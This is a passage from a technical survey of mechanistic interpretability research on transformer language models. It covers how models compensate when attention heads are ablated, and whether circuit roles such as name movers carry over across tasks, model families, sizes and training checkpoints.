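Rushing and Nanda traced the MLPs' part of self-repair to individual neurons. A neuron that normally cancels part of what a head adds to a logit cancels less when the head is ablated, an effect they call anti-erasure. Copy suppression heads compensate for ablated name movers in the same way.

Head 10.11 in Pythia-160M comes just before the last MLP. When it was ablated, the neuron that made up for most of the loss on each token usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative, even though the MLP as a whole was helping the prediction. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

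This is partly to be expected when picking the largest change among 11,008 neurons. Around 40% of the neurons in a layer each changed by a small amount, and many of these changes cancelled out, so a few large ones can add up to more than the total repair. The strongest neurons also differed from text to text. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten strongest for each token in the Pythia model, no neuron was on more than 16% of the lists. "Erasure neuron" therefore describes what a neuron does on some text, and there is little evidence that any neuron generally repairs a particular head.

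Opposition of this kind is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and appeared later. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

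A layer that partly cancels the previous layer's output will cancel less when that layer writes less, which would look like compensation in an ablation study. But this can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families that didn't show this cancellation. The study also compared whole output vectors, and much of what one layer cancels may not affect the prediction of the next word.

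### Layers that improve a running guess

The iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss, may explain why training produces heads in different layers that can do the same job. It holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the prediction and that many components each act to reduce its remaining error. The IOI backups fit this hypothesis if the name movers normally erase a cue that both groups respond to, because ablating the name movers would then leave the cue in the stream for a later head.

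For further evidence, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to that head's own input and ran the head again. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less the second time, and the drop grew with the amount they added. Such a "self-repressing" head might be writing a signal that its task is done. Other heads contributed more, and some did both. The hypothesis doesn't obviously predict these other behaviors, and adding three times a head's output to its input produces inputs far from any the model normally encounters.

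There is also evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis as a general explanation. Previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. The S-inhibition heads are stronger counterevidence because they depend on results from several earlier layers, and a model can't easily repeat a chain like that in every layer. Iterative inference may fit heads that write the answer better than it fits heads that prepare it.

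### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a single explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, and ablation only changes the input to that response.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

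Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its value on the partner minus its value on the original. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's value. The same formula applies to the invented head that writes 5 on its own prompt and 3 on the comparison prompt, with a mean of 4. Here $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −2, so $\lambda = v - 4$:

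| Intervention | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 3 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 |

On this scale, zero ablation moves the head five units from its normal value, while mean ablation moves it one. The dose from a single method can also vary between prompts. If a resampled value comes from a prompt with the same answer as the original, the dose is close to 1 and almost nothing changes. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens.

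Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at different doses. The units were neurons or single directions in the weights of heads and MLPs. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that a unit $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is its response to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.40. The neuron lowers the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is at its midpoint, and by almost nothing when the core has its partner's value. It follows the same rule in all three cases, although an ablation study would report this as compensation.

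Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. After fitting the lines, Ahmad and colleagues ran doses of ½ and −½, and the lines predicted the results to within 9% of each unit's range in the median case.

This is good evidence that the responses are gradual, but weaker evidence that they follow a law. The figure of 68 includes every unit with a clear slope, whether or not a line fits it well. A curve through the same three fitted doses predicted the new results considerably better than the line. The units also came from a list of those whose weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the line can't predict what zero ablation does to the invented head.

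### Are backups recruited or already responding?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit. They used the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11 on pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Seven heads had reliable, roughly linear responses, all with negative slopes. The copy suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had nearly flat responses. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became linear when they controlled 10.7 along with the core.

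A counterweight head can still help the answer, because a negative slope only means that a unit's contribution rises as the core's signal falls. One direction in a Mistral attention head has $\text{own}_r = 0.30$ and $\gamma_r = -0.08$. It contributes 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 when the core is neutral, so it helps in both cases. A weak name mover that grows stronger after the removal would show the same pattern, so for backups of this kind, the counterweight account is compatible with the description of backups as heads that help.

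They do conflict over a truly dormant head, the kind of backup that Gong and colleagues set out to find. If such a head did not respond to small changes in the name movers and switched on only after a large one, the standing-slope account would be wrong for that head. Ahmad and colleagues call this "genuine gating" and say their results don't rule it out.

Head 10.6 is a possible case. Its slope was close to zero, yet its direct contribution tripled when the name movers were set to zero. The evidence is weak, however, because the slopes depend on which run supplies the replacement output. The near-zero slope came from replacing 10.6's output with its output in an unmodified run. When the replacement came from a run in which the core had also received a dose, as in the true-or-false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

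The dose scale may also miss what some backups respond to. The scale would be exact if a head's output were a single number, but the output is a vector, and the zero vector needn't lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" changes the part of a name mover's output that identifies the name. Any part shared by both names stays at every dose, while zero ablation removes it. McDougall and colleagues found that something other than the predicted name suppresses the backup heads. If that signal is the same for every name, the experiment with exchanged names couldn't have revealed how the backups respond to it.

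### An account of the whole loss

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the compensation into parts that add up. They remove "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name in IOI sentences and raise its logit, and use the identity

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where

- $H$ is the fall in the logit difference
- $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the removed heads
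- $R$ is the gain from copy suppression heads that now suppress less
- $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, setting the ten strongest retrieval heads to zero led to 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response $B$ accounted for 0.51 of this, weaker copy suppression for 0.32, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

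They then removed roughly the same direct contribution from six Pythia models and tested them on 2,000 new sentences:

| Model | Lost ($D$) | Suppression ($R$) | Backup ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Harm ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
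| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost, so removing heads that support the right name increased its lead. The 12B model restored about a third of its loss. The main mechanism also varied across models. In the 410M model it was copy suppression, whereas in the 1B model a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response from attention. Copy suppression therefore can't explain self-repair in general, even on this one task.

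$B$ is a net figure in which responses in opposite directions cancel, so a small net response in a large model doesn't mean that few heads respond. In the 12B model, the attention heads' part of $B$ was only 0.07, but the harm rose by 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues complicates the idea that backup heads react directly to what the missing heads wrote. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected backup heads but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads barely responded, although they had contributed more after a full ablation. Copy suppression heads did respond to the cut. In these Pythia models, backup heads therefore seem to react to changes that reach them through other components. A standing slope could still describe the overall response, since Ahmad and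 colleagues let intermediate components react too, but the slope would be a property of a whole route through the model, not of the backup head alone.

### How much of the repair is normalisation?

The four studies give very different answers:

| Study | Contribution of normalisation | Score | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | none, because they held it fixed | one logit | resample a layer |
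| Rushing and Nanda | roughly 30% of a head's direct effect | one logit | resample a head |
| Gupta and colleagues | about 14% of the repair in GPT-2 XL; 1% to 15% of the lost contribution in Pythia | difference between two names | zero or weaken several heads |
| Ahmad and colleagues | at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked | difference between true and false | swap the core's value |

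The choice of score probably explains much of the gap. Rescaling multiplies whatever remains after ablation, so it changes larger scores more. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3, while a logit difference of 4 rises by 0.08. This also fits the large errors that Baroni and colleagues found for single logits when they ignored LayerNorm.

The intervention also matters, because deleting a large output tends to shorten the residual stream, while a swap replaces it with one of similar size. In two of the models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, larger doses lengthened the stream on true statements, which works against the supposed repair. They also point out that rescaling can't change the sign of a unit's contribution, whereas their main examples changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it. They don't extend their low estimate to deletion, so it doesn't contradict Rushing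 and Nanda's figure.

### What this does to rankings and roles

Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an ablation study can underestimate them and still find them. Suppose one head has ten times the effect of another. If the model repairs 60% of the first head's effect and none of the second's, the first still scores four times as high. Ablation is less reliable for heads of borderline importance, because the amount of repair differs from head to head.

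This reassurance does not hold for the IOI circuit, where resampling ranked name mover 9.6 near the bottom. Tests on artificial models may not reveal such cases. Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods use small transformers whose weights come from a known program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these for interactions between each component and the rest of the model, and found practically none in 99 of them. A method that ignores self-repair could do well on such models and still miss name movers in GPT-2.

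Rushing and Nanda suggest reducing the problem by freezing LayerNorm, avoiding zero ablation and using path patching. But Wang and colleagues' version of path patching still lets MLP outputs change, so it doesn't remove the effect of neurons that stop erasing.

A small total effect is weak evidence against a head's claimed role if the head has a large direct effect and passes a copying test. It is also risky to infer a component's role from a larger contribution after an ablation, because the component may be a substitute for the missing head, a suppressor with less to suppress, or a component whose output LayerNorm has scaled up. A researcher can check the last possibility by holding LayerNorm's $\sigma$ fixed, and can distinguish the other two by looking at what the component writes in the intact model.

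A single ablation can't show whether a substitute was dormant. Reducing the name movers' whole output to zero in small steps would be more informative for head 10.6. A standing response should appear from the first step, while a gated one would appear only after some threshold.

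## Whether head roles hold across tasks, models and sizes

The label "name mover" comes from one task in one small model. It would be more useful if the same heads did the same job on other tasks, or if other models had similar heads. Researchers have looked in new settings for the same set of heads, the same connections between heads, and the same function, whichever heads perform it.

### Consistency, necessity and specificity

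Li and Subramani, whose circuits were hardly specific to a task, also measured how stable the circuits are from one example to the next. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every head and MLP and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit $S$ contains the components that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits $C_i$. They then calculated three quantities:

- *Consistency* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to $S$, or $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |S \cap C_i| / |C_i|$.
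- *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost by removing $S$ instead of a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs, as a fraction of normal accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit.

They used two fast search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the units. These are the results over six tasks and five models:

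| Units and search method | Consistency (median) | Necessity, zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs mostly recur from example to example, but they are much less specific to a task than neuron circuits, which recur less consistently. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation changes little. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two methods have a correlation of 0.97, so their low task specificity isn't a side effect of zero ablation.

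The high consistency is weaker evidence about heads than it seems. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, and its average EAP-IG circuit for an IOI example contains 22 MLPs and 2 heads. Because the method picks nearly every MLP each time, its circuits are bound to look consistent. The Llama and Qwen circuits are better evidence about heads, because most of their components are heads.

The search method also affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A list of "the heads for IOI" therefore depends heavily on the search method used to find them.

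Addition was the only task with components clearly specific to it. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had earlier reported more encouraging results in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They used path patching to compare IOI with a task about colored objects in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. Each prompt in the colored-objects task gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The model always named one of the three colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

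The two circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. Like the IOI circuit, the colored-objects circuit begins with heads that detect a repeated word and ends with movers. In between, three "content gatherer" heads take the place of IOI's inhibition heads. They attend to the question and steer the movers towards the right color rather than away from a wrong answer. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is about chance. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

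Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two circuits because every task needs it, not because the tasks share an algorithm. This is a fair objection to the 78% figure alone, but it has less force against the rest of the study. Only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium uses to complete a range of years are also in its IOI circuit, so not every pair of tasks has a large overlap. The 78% figure also counts only heads, whereas much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found comes from MLPs.

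An intervention gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. In the colored-objects task, the inhibition heads normally spread their attention over all the colors and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues forced them, along with one negative mover head, to attend only to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some improvement was expected, since the intervention supplied the information about which colors were wrong. But the mover heads, which weren't modified, also attended less to the wrong colors, as they would in the IOI circuit. The connection from inhibition heads to movers therefore works on colors as well as names, even though the model normally makes poor use of it in this task.

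A third task suggests a broader description of the movers. Four of the seven heads that write the answer to "The capital of France is" also act as movers in the other two tasks. Here they attend to "France" but promote "Paris", and path patching traced the information they pass on back to earlier MLPs at the word "France". Saying that these heads pass on what the residual stream contains at the word they attend to therefore fits better than saying that they copy the word.

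The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI and the ten with the largest on the colored-objects task. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. This is a strict test for XL, because ten heads are less than 1% of its 1,200. Four of XL's top ten IOI heads still acted as movers on the colored-objects task, and another acted as a negative mover.

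### Labels that held in part at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They studied multiple-choice questions, in particular how the model gets from the right answer to its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version can't do this, and scored 26% when it had to give a letter, against 68% for the large model.

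They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that together made up 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another was enough to recover most of the model's accuracy on the first prompt's answer. They sorted the heads into four groups by attention pattern:

- *Correct-letter* heads attend to the letter of the right answer.
- *Uniform* heads attend to all four letters about equally.
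- *Single-letter* heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- *Amplification* heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

Lieberum and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the groups aren't sharp. The role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their late position and attention pattern.

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct-letter heads look for "the nth item in a list". They reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, using prompts with the options A to D. This did not hurt performance on such prompts, even when the punctuation between the options changed. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, however, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the label "correct letter" is accurate for A to D but only partly accurate for other letters. With the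 numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but the whole model also did badly on numbered options, so this result is weak evidence about the label.

A head's place in the circuit carried over better. Head 24.18 attends to the text of the right answer and affects the queries of the correct-letter heads. Lieberum and colleagues called it a content gatherer, and Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for the heads in GPT-2 medium. Two very different models, on different tasks, therefore both have a head that attends to the relevant content and steers a later copying head. In Chinchilla, largely the same components also mattered for an artificial multiple-choice task that needs no factual knowledge.

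### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared six models from different families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which every model answered with at least 98% accuracy. For each head, they ran the question with the numbers swapped, inserted the head's output from the original question, and measured what share of the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" this restored. In the four Qwen models, they also path-patched connections between heads.

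| Model | Three strongest heads | Strongest connection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | not tested |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models do the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many components. The table supports this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's.

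To see where the answer first becomes visible, they also projected the residual stream onto its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" questions were mixed just before the layer with the strongest head and separate just after it. In Llama they were already separate two layers before that point, and in Gemma they began to separate about seven layers before. The strongest heads in Llama and Gemma may therefore only pass on a signal that other components have computed. This is reasonable evidence of a difference between model families, but two directions are a small part of the stream, and the Qwen models could hold the answer earlier in some other direction.

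The connections varied even within the Qwen family. In the two smallest models, a single earlier head feeds both of the strongest heads. In the 4-billion-parameter model, no connection restored more than 2% of the logit difference, although Bhardia and colleagues describe the structure seen in the two smallest as consistent across all the Qwen models.

### When tied scores look like agreement

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. Some were ordinary dense models, and others were sparse, with most of their weights held at zero during training. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one and measured the overlap between the top ten items from each, where 1 means the two lists are identical.

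| What they compared | Overlap, solved examples | Overlap, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The first version of the paper, in July 2026, reported that the set of selected heads stayed stable but the exact connections did not. The revised version shows that the agreement in heads came mostly from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took the lowest-numbered ones. If 100 heads tie for ten places in both models, this rule gives two identical lists, whereas drawing ten at random for each model gives lists with about one head in common, an overlap of roughly 0.05.

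Sheng and Fu also ranked heads by a different method that produced no ties at the cutoff. The overlap was 0.006, about what chance would give. The study therefore gives no good evidence that either the heads or their connections carried over from the dense model to the sparse one.

The two models may still work the same way. A head's number is arbitrary, so models can use the same mechanism in heads with different numbers. In the one pair of circuits that Sheng and Fu describe in detail, both models followed the same steps with different components. A single example is weak evidence, but it shows why comparing head numbers is a poor test of whether a role carries over to another model.

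Repeated circuit searches can find different connections even when the model is unchanged. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated a search on image classifiers with different random seeds, and only 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Connections that start from attention heads were among the least stable. Using more images made the circuits more stable, so some of the variation comes from small samples.

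### Roles over many generated tokens

Most of these tasks end in a one-word answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for heads that matter while a model writes out its reasoning. They gave 32 short maths word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B. For every token of the written reasoning, they inserted each head's output into a run without reasoning, at the point where the answer begins.

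Patching one head at a time had little effect, but patching a larger set together moved the model's predictions much closer to those it makes after reasoning. The set combined the three strongest heads for each part of speech among the reasoning tokens. Patching in outputs from a different problem also helped, though less, so the heads carry information beyond the numbers in one problem.

Setting the chosen heads to zero reduced the number of correct answers from 21 out of 32 to 0. Removing random heads left 12 correct. A stricter control removed heads chosen for how strongly the model reacted when they received random numbers, which left 4 correct. With so few problems, the difference between 0 and 4 is weak evidence that the chosen heads do anything special for reasoning. Removing them also reduced the number of correct answers on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 11 to 3.

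It's hard to assign roles from an experiment like this. The heads stay at zero for every generated token, so one early mistake affects all the text that follows. The damaged model sometimes lost the phrase "The answer is", garbled numbers or mixed in material from the example problem. A head that helps prevent any of these errors would look like a reasoning head. Dura and colleagues say they can't separate the heads' individual roles. Supplying the correct reasoning up to some point and testing only the next token would at least stop early mistakes from building up.

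### Functions outlast the heads that perform them

The clearest evidence on whether a function stays with the same heads comes from checkpoints saved throughout training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the IOI circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model could still do the task.

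At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used functional tests and ablation to identify heads of each type, then path-patched the connections between types. For example, they compared the effect of S-inhibition heads through the name movers with the effect of all earlier heads that could act through the name movers. The type being tested usually accounted for more than half of the effect, and this share stayed fairly steady through training even as individual heads changed roles. The same steps appeared in all the model sizes, except that the smallest model didn't use duplicate-token heads.

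Pythia models share a design and training data, so the result may not extend to other families. A different initialization can also change what the heads do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained from different random initializations. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable.

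Of the three kinds of claim, claims about function replicate best. Sets of heads replicate fairly well between examples of one task, and sometimes between related tasks in the same model, but a list of head numbers has no clear meaning in another model. Individual connections replicate worst. The Pythia results show that connections between types of head replicate much better, and these are closer to claims about function.

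Functions may have an advantage in this comparison because their descriptions are broad. Many mechanisms fit the description "moves names", while the more exact description of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads soon proved to have exceptions. A head's function also doesn't determine whether it helps the model. The negative name movers hurt GPT-2 small on IOI, but their counterparts in GPT-2 medium and Pythia help because they lower the logit of the wrong name.
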